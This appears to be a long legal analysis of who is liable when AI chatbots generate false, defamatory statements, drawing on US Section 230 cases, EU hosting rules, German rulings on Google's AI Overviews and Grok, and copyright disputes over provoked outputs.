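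Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor who writes about advertising, thought Seeborg had reached his answer "relatively easily" and that company boards should worry about it (*Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, 2026). Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, three lawyers at the firm Katten, are more critical. They argue that a generative tool should count as neutral because its output depends on the user's input and it works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. They add that Seeborg could have denied immunity on the ground that Meta contributed materially to the advertisements, without calling it their creator. Being called the creator matters because a company that only helps with a fraud is usually liable only if it knew about the fraud, while the creator of a false advertisement can be liable without knowing.

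*Bouck* has limited weight as a precedent. Seeborg had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, and his decision does not bind other judges. In June he dismissed the case anyway, because federal securities law bars this kind of claim under state law. The investors had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta made the false statements, but that argument also turned their suit into a securities case. An appeals court may therefore never review what he wrote about AI. In its August 2026 survey of the cases, *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, the law firm Crowell & Moring still described immunity for generative AI features as "an issue of first impression", meaning that courts have yet to decide it.

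### Should generated text have immunity?

Law professors Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded discussion of the Starbuck case, that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content at all. A writer in Reason, a magazine that generally defends Section 230, likewise treats the chatbot as the speaker of its own answers. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law in Congress, have said they did not mean it to cover such tools. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond the activities the statute protects.

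Gorsuch was alluding to the passage that best supports the other side. Congress defined the protected services to include providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or reorganise or translate it. It therefore expected these services to process other people's words as well as carry them. A chatbot that condenses five web pages into a paragraph arguably does what the definition describes.

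Courts have also granted immunity for automated processing that created a false impression. Colin O'Kroley searched for his name on Google and found an extract from a list of Texas court cases that showed the words "indecency with a child" just before his name. The words belonged to the previous case on the list. He sued, and in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) a federal appeals court held that Google was immune because it had only shortened and displayed someone else's text.

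*O'Kroley* helps a developer whose model shortens a real document badly, but it doesn't cover the builder's case, because every word O'Kroley saw was in the original. The definition only identifies who may claim the protection. The company must still show that the information came from someone else, but the mention of eleven customers came only from the chatbot.

Another argument for immunity is practical. The threat of suits might push developers to make chatbots refuse questions about named people. But immunity could leave some targets of false statements with nobody to sue. If the chatbot invented the investigation and told twenty potential customers separately, each in answer to a neutral question, none of the customers would have defamed the builder, and the developer would be the only possible defendant.

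Companies have been reluctant to test the immunity defence. Google did not rely on it when it asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's suit. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, did not raise it in a suit over harm to a user. A commentator told Fortune (2025) that this was a kind of recognition that the defence probably wouldn't work. Companies may also prefer to leave the question open rather than risk a ruling that every later plaintiff would cite against them.

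### Why the host is usually safe

The homeowner provided the picture and Facebook, for example, wrote nothing in the post, so Section 230 protects the site even if the builder complains and nobody removes the post. The leading case is *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Someone had posted advertisements for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran said that America Online was slow to act on his complaints. The court ruled for the company, reasoning that if a complaint could create liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about.

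More recent rulings mostly follow the same approach. In *Joan Doe v. Snap*, a Delaware case from October 2025, the court dismissed claims against Snap, Apple and Verizon over user-created material, regardless of how the plaintiff labelled them (Goldman's *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*). The main exception is *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware held that TikTok's recommendations to a child were its own speech. Under that ruling, a builder in Pennsylvania might sue a site for recommending the screenshot, though he would still have to show that recommending a post amounts to asserting its contents.

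A host would also lose its protection for anything it added. Some sites now use AI to summarise users' discussions. If one of those summaries included the claim that the state had investigated the builder, the site would be in the same position as the chatbot's developer.

Section 230 may now be a more expensive defence for hosts. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection (*People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026). The company can still use the defence to avoid liability, but it does not avoid the lawsuit. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that courts have been weakening the statute for three or four years while Congress has only talked about changing it. A small forum that cannot afford a long case may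 delete the post. That would suit the builder, but the forum would be just as likely to delete it if his complaint were false.

### People who pass it on

Section 230 protects users as well as companies, as Valerie Brannon and Eric Holmes of the Congressional Research Service point out in *Section 230* (2024). In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that the law protected Ilena Rosenthal, who ran an online discussion group and had posted someone else's article accusing a doctor of stalking a radio producer. The plaintiffs said she kept distributing such material after a warning that it was false. The court admitted that protecting people who knowingly spread libels was disturbing, but found no basis in the statute for treating active users differently from passive ones.

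A New Hampshire case, *Banaian v. Bascom* (2022), has facts closer to the builder's. A student hacked a school website to add sexual claims about a teacher, and another student tweeted a picture of the altered page. The state's supreme court held that the people who retweeted it were immune.

The strangers who copied the builder's screenshot into other groups can rely on both decisions, because they took no part in creating the accusation. The statute overrides the republication rule for them. A stranger who adds "this man is a crook, I know three of his victims" has written something new and has no protection for that sentence.

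The homeowner is in a weaker position. The California court noted that someone sufficiently involved in creating a post becomes an original source of it. A person who mentions the fraud investigation in the question and then publishes the answer, with the details the AI added, is at least partly responsible for the content. If the developer defended itself by arguing that the accusation came from the prompt, that argument would strengthen the builder's case against the homeowner.

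Suppose instead that the homeowner asked a neutral question, such as "Has the state ever investigated this builder?", and posted the chatbot's invented answer without comment. If the company created the answer, the homeowner was passing on information from another content provider and could claim the same immunity as Rosenthal, even without making a phone call to check it. The builder would then have to sue the company, which might have a strong defence on other grounds in the builder's state.

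That argument hasn't been tested for chatbot answers, and *Batzel v. Smith* (2003) weakens it. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that information counts as "provided" only if a reasonable person would think its source meant it for publication online. A chatbot's answer to one user looks more like a private message, although a share button beside it would suggest it was meant for publication.

Editing can also remove the protection. Cropping out a chatbot's remark that it had found no evidence for a rumour would be like deleting the word "not" from a denial.

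### When one company does everything

On the social network X, the developer, deployer and host of the chatbot Grok belong to one group. xAI, which develops Grok, has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. A user can tag Grok in a post, and its reply appears publicly below. This feature became available to paying subscribers in December 2024, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake*. If the homeowner had asked about the builder this way, the false answer would have been public as soon as Grok produced it, without anyone sharing a screenshot.

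*Roommates.com* suggests treating each piece of content separately, since that site had immunity for its comments box but not for its questionnaire. The user's question is the user's content, so X has the same immunity for hosting it as any other site. Grok's reply is at least partly the company's content, even though the company also runs the site.

X claimed Section 230 protection as a host in April 2025, when it challenged a Minnesota law banning AI fakes meant to influence elections (The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns*, 2025). That challenge concerned what users post. The writer Ashley St. Clair, who sued xAI over sexualised images of her, took the contrary position in her complaint: "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation" (quoted in The Verge).

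If somebody posts a screenshot of Grok's false answer on Facebook, Facebook has the usual protection. If they post it on X, however, the site may not be able to describe the answer as another provider's information, because its own corporate group helped to write it. X could argue that the site and the model belong to separate legal entities, and a court would have to decide how much that matters.

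Suits over Grok's images may produce the first ruling. Three Tennessee teenagers filed one such suit in March (Miller, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, 2026). But much of the litigation so far has been about where the cases should be heard. In the class action that KQED covers, xAI wants to move the case from California to Texas. In July a federal judge in New York refused to pause the transfer of another woman's suit to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026).

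### The European Union's hosting exemption

Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU regulation, a host is not liable for content it stores at a user's request if it doesn't know the content is illegal, or if it removes or blocks the content quickly after finding out. Hosts don't have to search for illegal posts, but they must give people an easy way to report them. A report counts as knowledge if it would let a careful host recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

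Under these rules, the builder's complaint would matter much more than it does in the United States. Simply claiming that the post is a lie would probably not be enough, since the host can't tell who is right. A letter from the attorney general's office confirming that there was no investigation would be much harder to ignore. The United States has a comparable duty for intimate images, including AI fakes, which sites must remove within 48 hours of a valid request under the Take It Down Act of 2025. The act does not cover false accusations of fraud.

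In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), a case about insults to an Austrian politician, the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts may order a host to remove posts identical or equivalent to one they have found unlawful. In December 2025 the same court held that Russmedia, whose Romanian marketplace had carried a false advertisement presenting a woman as offering sexual services, could not use the older version of the hosting exemption to escape its duties under data-protection law.

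The exemption covers only companies that provide services, so the strangers who copied the screenshot could not rely on it as American users rely on Section 230. The strangers' liability would depend on each country's defamation law. The exemption also fits chatbots poorly, because it covers information that a user supplies. The homeowner supplied only the question, and a Munich court has already treated an AI summary as Google's own content.

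### Bills in Congress

Congress has not changed Section 230 to deal with AI. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would remove a company's protection from claims that involve its use or provision of generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it quickly that December. The bill is worded so broadly that an ordinary host offering an AI writing aid might lose its protection for posts that users wrote with it. In December 2025 a group of senators from both parties, led by Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin, proposed repealing all of Section 230 after two years.

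Broader AI legislation has stalled as well. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, while members of Congress introduced many new ones (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

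The Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then, and President Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws on AI to remain but thinks a federal standard is possible. A standard that overrode state law could affect the developer directly, because defamation is a state-law claim.

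If courts already deny immunity to generated text, Hawley's bill would add little to the builder's claim against the developer. Full repeal would matter far more to the host and to the strangers who copied the screenshot. They would lose their protection even though they knew less than the homeowner about where the accusation came from.

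## Have other courts accepted the user's prompt as an excuse?

German and English courts have generally not accepted a user's prompt as an excuse for an AI company, at least when the prompt was an ordinary one. A Munich court has suggested that the result might be different if the user had deliberately provoked the output. Companies have made this argument mostly in copyright and trademark cases, but in 2026 another chamber of the same Munich court ruled on false accusations much like those against the builder.

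### False accusations in Google's AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop making certain claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). One publisher runs an online shop, Verlagshaus24, for twelve publishing brands. The other, GeraMond, belongs to the first and sells books and magazines on technology and history.

In January 2026, searches for the shop's name together with *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam", produced overviews that began with "Yes". One stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices and claimed that it tricked customers into subscriptions, demanded money they had already paid, often changed its name and ignored letters. Another stated that there were signs of scams and added that the publisher billed people after telephone calls that had never taken place. Both ended with advice on what to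 do.

According to *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the system had confused the publishers with shady firms. A representative swore that the publishers had no connection with those firms, and Google offered nothing of substance to contradict this. The first source the overview listed was a law firm's warning about someone else, and it did not mention the publishers.

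The search resembled a leading prompt because it put an accusation next to a name, but Google had suggested the accusation. Nobody disputed that autocomplete offered the word for "scam" when someone typed the shop's name. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a law firm's comparison of two German rulings, explains that a user who selected the suggestion saw the overview above the ordinary results. A customer who only wanted the shop's telephone number could therefore have ended up reading that the shop was a fraud.

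Google mentioned the query mainly to object that the publishers hadn't specified which search terms the ban would cover. The court replied that it didn't need the search terms, because the order identified the banned statements. On responsibility, it held that neither the query nor the suggested word was at issue. Google's system had formulated its own answer, which, the court added in brackets, was not a question.

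The same distinction would help the builder, because the homeowner asked a question, even if it contained an accusation, and the chatbot stated the accusation as fact. The court's reasoning doesn't depend on autocomplete, so it would presumably apply to someone who typed "scam" without Google suggesting it. A company in a later case could still argue that Google's situation was different because Google had supplied both the question and the answer.

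### Why the court treated the summary as Google's own

Under German law, someone who directly infringes a person's rights can be ordered to stop even if they were not at fault. Someone who only contributes to the infringement has more limited duties. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, applied these limited duties to search engines, because search engines are essential to using the internet sensibly and can't check every page they list. They have to act only when someone alerts them to an obvious violation. Google wanted the same treatment for AI Overviews.

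The Munich court did not accept the user's prompt as an excuse. Google's overview did more than list pages. It gave a verdict and advice in its own words and under its own headings, and most importantly, it contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google had chosen to offer the system, and only Google could influence how it worked. It could also have compared the overview with the linked pages without contacting anyone. People don't need AI Overviews to use the internet, because the ordinary links already help them find things.

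The court also worried that the publishers would have nobody to sue. They couldn't demand a correction from the linked websites, which had never accused them of anything, and the lenient rule would require Google to act only if the falsehood were obvious. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists this lack of recourse among the main grounds of the judgment. The court therefore denied Google the European Union's hosting exemption. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as unusual.

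Google argued that users could see from the links that the overview rested on other people's pages, and that they knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that a person who makes a false statement isn't normally excused just because others could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, since many people read only the headline. The overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that if users had to open every link anyway, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

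Judge Cason reasoned almost the opposite way in *Walters*, where she expected a reasonable user to verify the answer. The facts explain part of the difference, since ChatGPT had told the journalist that it couldn't open his link, while a Google user had to click on a symbol to find further explanation. But the courts also expected different things of readers. The builder's neighbours saw a complete paragraph with no links, so they resemble the Munich court's headline readers much more than they resemble the journalist.

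### What Google did after the complaint

The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Another search had produced a similar overview on 10 February.

The court left open whether Google had a duty to check an overview before someone complained, because the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. It refused to limit the duty to obvious falsehoods. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, suggests that this point may matter more to search companies than the question of whose words the overviews are.

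Later overviews warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google attributed the change to a machine-learning update and argued that the danger had passed. The court disagreed because the old claims might reappear and Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty for breaking it. The change still matters to the argument over what developers can do because it shows that a system can learn to tell two businesses apart, although Google did not claim to have corrected this mix-up by hand.

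Google also tried to defend some of the claims as true, citing customers who complained online about unfulfilled subscriptions. For claims this damaging, German law puts the burden of proof on the defendant, unlike American law, so Google had to show that they were true. The court held that reviews by unknown customers didn't do so. The publishers lost on two points. They hadn't disproved the claim that they worked with a debt-collection company, which the court considered too mild to put the burden on Google, and one of the sentences they objected to appeared in neither overview.

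The court treated "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a factual claim. But it gave that protection little weight because the opinion rested on false facts and came from an algorithm rather than reflecting a person's belief. Volokh's view is that AI output deserves protection mainly for its readers' sake. On that view, it wouldn't matter much that no one at Google held the opinion.

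The ruling is an interim injunction from a trial court. It awards no damages, though Google could be fined up to €250,000 for each breach. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. According to Ferra.ru's *Google обжалует решение суда ФРГ по ошибкам в ИИ-ответах* (2026), a Russian summary of a Reuters report, Google says most overviews are accurate but accepts that some lose context or misread a page. No appeal court appears to have ruled yet.

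### Other German rulings

Google's autocomplete function had already caused a dispute about whether users were to blame. In a case the Federal Court of Justice decided in May 2013, the founder of a food supplement company complained that Google added the words "Scientology" and "fraud" to his name. Google argued that the suggestions merely reflected what other people had searched for, which put the blame on earlier users.

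The court still found Google responsible in principle for the suggestions, because its own program had processed the searches and put the words together. But to avoid making Google liable for too much, the court held that it normally has to act only after it learns of a possible violation. The users' searches therefore reduced Google's duties but didn't remove them. The Munich court thought an AI Overview clearly went further than autocomplete, because autocomplete only suggests a query.

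The Hamburg Regional Court issued a short order against xAI in September 2025. A month earlier, Grok had replied to a user on X with a list of German institutions that supposedly depended on state money. The list included the campaigning association Campact, which denies receiving any. heise online's *LG Hamburg* notes that Campact doesn't even have the tax advantages that German law gives to charities.

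LG Hamburg (2025) held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on an account it operates. The court rejected the idea that X users would discount a claim because an AI wrote it. If anything, it thought users would give such a claim more weight, because the chatbot advertises its answers as fact-based.

The order reveals little about prompts, however. The user had apparently asked for examples of institutions that relied on state funding, which would have encouraged Grok to supply some, but the judges did not discuss the prompt. They decided without a hearing, and xAI had a chance to respond but submitted nothing about whether the claim was true. The order is better evidence that a company answers for what its chatbot posts in public. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, an entry in the law firm's case tracker, records that Campact discovered the claim because anyone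 could read the exchange. The builder could not have discovered the homeowner's chat that way because it was private.

Google did better in a trademark case that the Berlin Regional Court II decided on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling. A perfume company objected to AI Overviews that recommended cheaper "scent twins" of its products and linked to the shops selling them. The court held that Google had not used the trademarks in its own advertising. It reasoned that users would understand the text as a summary of other websites and knew that Google didn't sell perfume.

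SKW Schwarz considers the Berlin and Munich rulings compatible because the Berlin overview stayed close to the search results and had a link for each statement. Grünecker thinks the rulings conflict and prefers the Berlin view, partly because a system generates its summaries in response to prompts and draws on outside sources. That argument is reasonable for a summary that repeats what somebody else published, but much less persuasive in the builder's case. No source mentioned an investigation, and a chatbot's correct answers are also responses to prompts.

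### Song lyrics from simple prompts

The fullest discussion of prompts comes from a copyright case. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". In November 2025 the Munich court ruled mostly for GEMA. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records that GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the text of a song, then for its author, its chorus or its first verse.

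OpenAI accused GEMA of provoking the answers. It said GEMA's lawyers had tried their prompts several times and had used customised versions of ChatGPT, whose instructions described the chatbot as an expert that knew every song and could reproduce the words in full. More generally, OpenAI argued that the user makes the copy, because the prompt determines the content and starts the process.

German courts have accepted a similar argument about online services that record radio programmes for their users, treating the user as the person who makes the copy. The Munich judges refused to extend it to ChatGPT because OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models on the lyrics and designed the system. They applied a test from criminal law that asks who controls the act, and found that setting off the copying with a prompt did not give the user control.

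The judges added that control could pass from OpenAI to a user who provoked the output. They did not define provocation and didn't need to, because they considered GEMA's prompts simple and found that the prompts had not dictated any content. So a company could still blame a user in a later case. But OpenAI's complaints about repeated attempts and about telling the chatbot it was an expert didn't change the result. People often ask a chatbot again or give it a role, so a user probably has to do more than that to provoke an output.

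GEMA lost the part of its case that came closest to defamation. ChatGPT had changed some of the lyrics but still credited them to the songwriters, which GEMA argued violated their personality rights. The court held that the false attribution affected only their professional lives and was not serious enough. The prompts played no part in this ruling. An accusation of fraud is far more damaging than a misquoted verse, so the builder could easily distinguish his case. OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

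### Watermarks and newspaper articles

The High Court in London never fully tested the argument about contrived prompts in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, which it decided in November 2025. Getty, a photograph agency, complained that the image generator Stable Diffusion could reproduce its pictures. Stability objected that Getty had obtained its examples by entering captions that closely matched the agency's own photographs. Getty dropped the complaint about reproduced pictures during the trial, along with its claim about training.

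Getty sued for trademark infringement because some generated pictures carried garbled versions of the watermarks that Getty and its subsidiary iStock put on their photographs. Stability argued that the user was responsible because the user controlled the prompt. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this because Stability controlled the training data and could have kept watermarked pictures out of it.

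But the judge also wanted evidence that real users in Britain would have seen the watermarks, and she did not treat every picture from Getty's experiments as proof. She found infringement for some early versions of the model and none for later ones, and called the infringement "historic and extremely limited in scope". She did not accept the user's prompt as an excuse, but Getty's victory was narrower because it was difficult to get watermarks from ordinary prompts.

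OpenAI made the most aggressive complaint about prompts in its dispute with *The New York Times*. The newspaper sued in December 2023 and attached a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles almost word for word. Many of the prompts were the opening of an article, which the model then continued. In February 2024 OpenAI told the New York court that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the examples. The *Times* replied that it had only used the product to look for evidence of copying.

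In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead without deciding whether the prompts were fair. Even if OpenAI is right about the number of attempts, it isn't clear how much that would excuse the company. Someone who types the first paragraph of an article hasn't supplied the fifth, so if the model produces the fifth word for word, the words must have come from its training. The number of attempts is more relevant to how often this happens to ordinary readers.

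In November 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. The news publishers wanted them partly to answer the accusation of hacking, since a sample that large should show whether people get the articles when they aren't trying to.

### How far this carries over to defamation

In all three disputes, the companies tried to separate what ordinary users get from what a determined opponent can extract. That distinction is harder to apply to false accusations, because an ordinary prompt can supply most of the falsehood. The GEMA judges relied on the fact that the prompts were simple and did not dictate content. The homeowner's question, "Why did the state investigate this builder?", was as simple as a request for lyrics, and an honest person might easily ask it, but it contained the accusation.

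The AI Overviews ruling suggests that the homeowner's prompt wouldn't excuse the company, at least in Germany. The search contained the word "scam", and the court still held Google responsible for confirming the suggestion and adding false details. The chatbot likewise confirmed an investigation and embellished it. If the homeowner had dictated every detail and asked only for better wording, the company would have a much stronger argument that the homeowner controlled the content.

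Provocation should arguably count for more in defamation than in copyright. A model that reproduces a song has learned the words in training, and even an elaborate prompt only brings them out. But the model has probably learned nothing about the builder, so an accusation against him depends much more on the user's wording and on chance. A jury might reasonably blame a user who spent an evening getting past a chatbot's refusals, even though OpenAI would remain responsible for lyrics that took as much effort to extract.

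Contrived output can do more harm in defamation, though. If only an elaborate prompt produces a song's lyrics, few people will get them that way, and the songwriter loses little. A contrived accusation can do harm after appearing only once, because thousands of people can read the screenshot. The effort put into the prompt makes the person who posted the screenshot more blameworthy but doesn't reduce the builder's loss.

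Courts will also have to establish what the user did before calling an output contrived. In *Starbuck*, Judge Adams would not accept Google's manipulation argument without evidence. Copyright owners can repeat their tests with neutral wording, and a memorised lyric will usually reappear. An invented accusation may never appear again, so the original conversation matters more as evidence.

The orders in the German rulings on false statements are also easier to win than damages, because a court can order a company to stop without finding that it was careless. Such an order would not compensate the builder for his two lost contracts. To recover damages in Germany, he would normally have to prove fault, and the wording of the prompt could matter again, because a company might reasonably have failed to foresee a prompt designed to defeat its safeguards.

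## When does responsibility fall on the business that put the model in front of the user?

A business that offers a chatbot can be liable for its false answers, most clearly when the answer is about the business itself. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him the wrong rules on refunds. The builder's case is harder. Suppose the homeowner asked about him through an assistant on a home-repair website, and the business that runs the site rents the model from a developer. The business doesn't claim to know about state investigations, and the homeowner raised the subject. But the business chose how the assistant works, and those choices affect whether it invents an investigation.

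### What the business can control

The website writes the system prompt, so it could tell the assistant to check that an event happened before explaining it, or to decline questions about accusations against named tradesmen. Declining would do almost no harm to a home-repair site, because its customers come for advice about gutters and boilers. The same rule would make ChatGPT withhold a lot of true information, so it seems fair to expect a business with a narrow purpose to restrict its assistant more tightly. A system prompt can also introduce errors, for example by asking for short answers, which make some models less accurate.

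The business also decides where the assistant gets its information. A model working from memory may invent an investigation, and one that searches the whole web may repeat a rumour. If the business connected the assistant to the state's licensing records, the assistant could reply that it had found nothing against him, though the business would have to test whether the model kept to the records.

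Warnings and share buttons mostly affect what happens after the model has made a false statement. A notice under the text box disappears when someone crops the screenshot, but a sentence inside the answer, such as "I found no official record of this", is harder to crop out. The share button could copy the question along with the answer. Some people would still take screenshots, but others would use the button if it was easier, and the people they shared it with would see that the accusation began as a question.

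Once the builder complains, the website needs a record of the conversation to tell whether the homeowner dictated the accusation or the model made it up. It can also block questions about him the same afternoon with a simple filter, which is much easier than retraining a model. The filter would also block questions about anyone who shares his name, but that hardly matters on a home-repair site. Some companies can go further, such as OpenAI, whose *Service Terms* allow it to remove a GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT built by someone else) at any time and without notice.

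### The airline that blamed its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, cheaper tickets for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's date, but two words in the answer linked to a page stating that the airline accepted no claims after travel. Moffatt bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto for more than C$1,600 and applied for the discount within a week.

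After months of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave false information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money.

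Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Rivers paraphrased this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was just part of the website, and a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. The argument would have been odd even if the chatbot had been a person, since companies are regularly held responsible for what their staff tell customers.

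The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another or know which part to trust. Judge Cason expected much more checking in *Walters*, but the journalist there had several specific reasons for doubt, while Moffatt was reading the seller's own description of its fares. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never supplied them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked. He awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

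The ruling is a weak precedent. Days after it came out, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially, in an email to other law academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since Moffatt used it before ChatGPT's release.

Rivers quotes the chatbot's answer but not Moffatt's question. His reasoning doesn't depend on the question, so the result would presumably have been the same if Moffatt had asked "How do I claim the discount after my trip?", which assumes that customers can. People ask a company about its rules because they don't know them, so some of their questions will contain wrong assumptions.

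The home-repair website would therefore struggle to argue that its assistant alone is responsible for its answers. But the airline owed a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The builder isn't the website's customer, so he would still have to rely on defamation law. The homeowner's position is closer to Moffatt's. If the homeowner cancelled a contract because of the false answer and lost a deposit, the website might owe compensation, although trusting a home-repair site about a state investigation is less reasonable than trusting an airline about its fares.

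### When the company says the product was for developers

Google used a different defence in the autumn of 2025, saying it had never intended the public to ask its Gemma model questions. Gemma is one of a family of small models that developers can download and build into their own products. At a Senate hearing on 29 October, the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn told a Google vice president that Gemma had invented a story in which someone accused Robby Starbuck of child rape and she publicly defended him.

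The next day, Blackburn (2025) sent Google's chief executive a second example. Asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma had replied that during her 1987 campaign for the Tennessee Senate, a state trooper accused her of pressuring him to obtain prescription drugs and said their relationship involved non-consensual acts. Blackburn wrote that there was no such trooper and no such accusation, and that her campaign was in 1998. The links to news articles that Gemma supplied led to error pages or unrelated stories.

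Google responded on X that it had seen reports of "non-developers" asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, its web-based tool for building AI software, and that it "never intended this to be a consumer tool", as quoted in Dataconomy's *Google pulls Gemma AI after senator says it fabricated a rape story* (2025). AI Studio required users to declare that they were developers. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio but kept it available to other companies' software, according to TechCrunch's *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio after Senator Blackburn accuses model* (2025).

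One news article, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*, describes the prompt as a leading question. It also notes that AI Studio lets users adjust a model in ways that may make falsehoods more likely, and suggests that users were unlikely to stumble on this answer. The settings could well have mattered, and Blackburn's letter doesn't mention them. But the question did not assume that anyone had accused Blackburn. It has the same form as "Has the state ever investigated this builder?", which is about as neutral as a question on that subject can be. If a company can blame users for asking that, it can blame them for any question about accusations.

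The distinction between a developer tool and a consumer product matters because someone testing a model expects mistakes and is responsible for adding safeguards before customers see it. Small models are useful because they are cheap to run, but they can't store reliable facts about every politician. If Google had to make each one safe as a source of facts, it might release fewer.

The distinction should count for less when anyone can get in by saying they are a developer, and even less once the company knows that ordinary people are using the tool. Google acted quickly, within about two days of Blackburn's letter. How the answer reaches people also matters, because neighbours who see a screenshot can't tell that it came from a tool for programmers.

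Blackburn called the distinction an admission that Google had released a model without safeguards it knew how to build. In her second letter, quoted by her office in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), she pointed out that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, made nothing up when asked the same question. This shows that Google had a better product for people who wanted facts and could have sent them to it. It doesn't prove that Google could have made Gemma equally reliable, because larger models generally make fewer such mistakes and a single question is a small test.

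She also objected that removing Gemma from AI Studio did nothing about the hundreds of other applications that already used it. She blamed Google for those too, but the businesses behind them share the responsibility. If the home-repair website had built its assistant on Gemma, Google could reasonably say that it had supplied a component and that the website chose to let the public question it. The website couldn't use the same defence, because its users are consumers. Google's defence would be weaker if it had promoted Gemma as a reliable source of facts or hidden how often the model made things up.

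### Who pays under the terms of use

AI companies' terms of use generally make the user responsible for checking an answer. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to evaluate output for accuracy "before using or sharing" it, with human review where appropriate. The consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, impose nearly the same duty and advise users not to rely on output "as the truth". Google attaches similar wording to its research assistant NotebookLM, according to ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' terms.

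Users may share answers under certain conditions. OpenAI bans passing output off as human writing. It also bans using output about a person for any purpose that could have "a legal or material impact" on them, which might cover posting an accusation of fraud. SpaceXSI requires users to credit its service, so a homeowner who cropped out Grok's name would break its rules.

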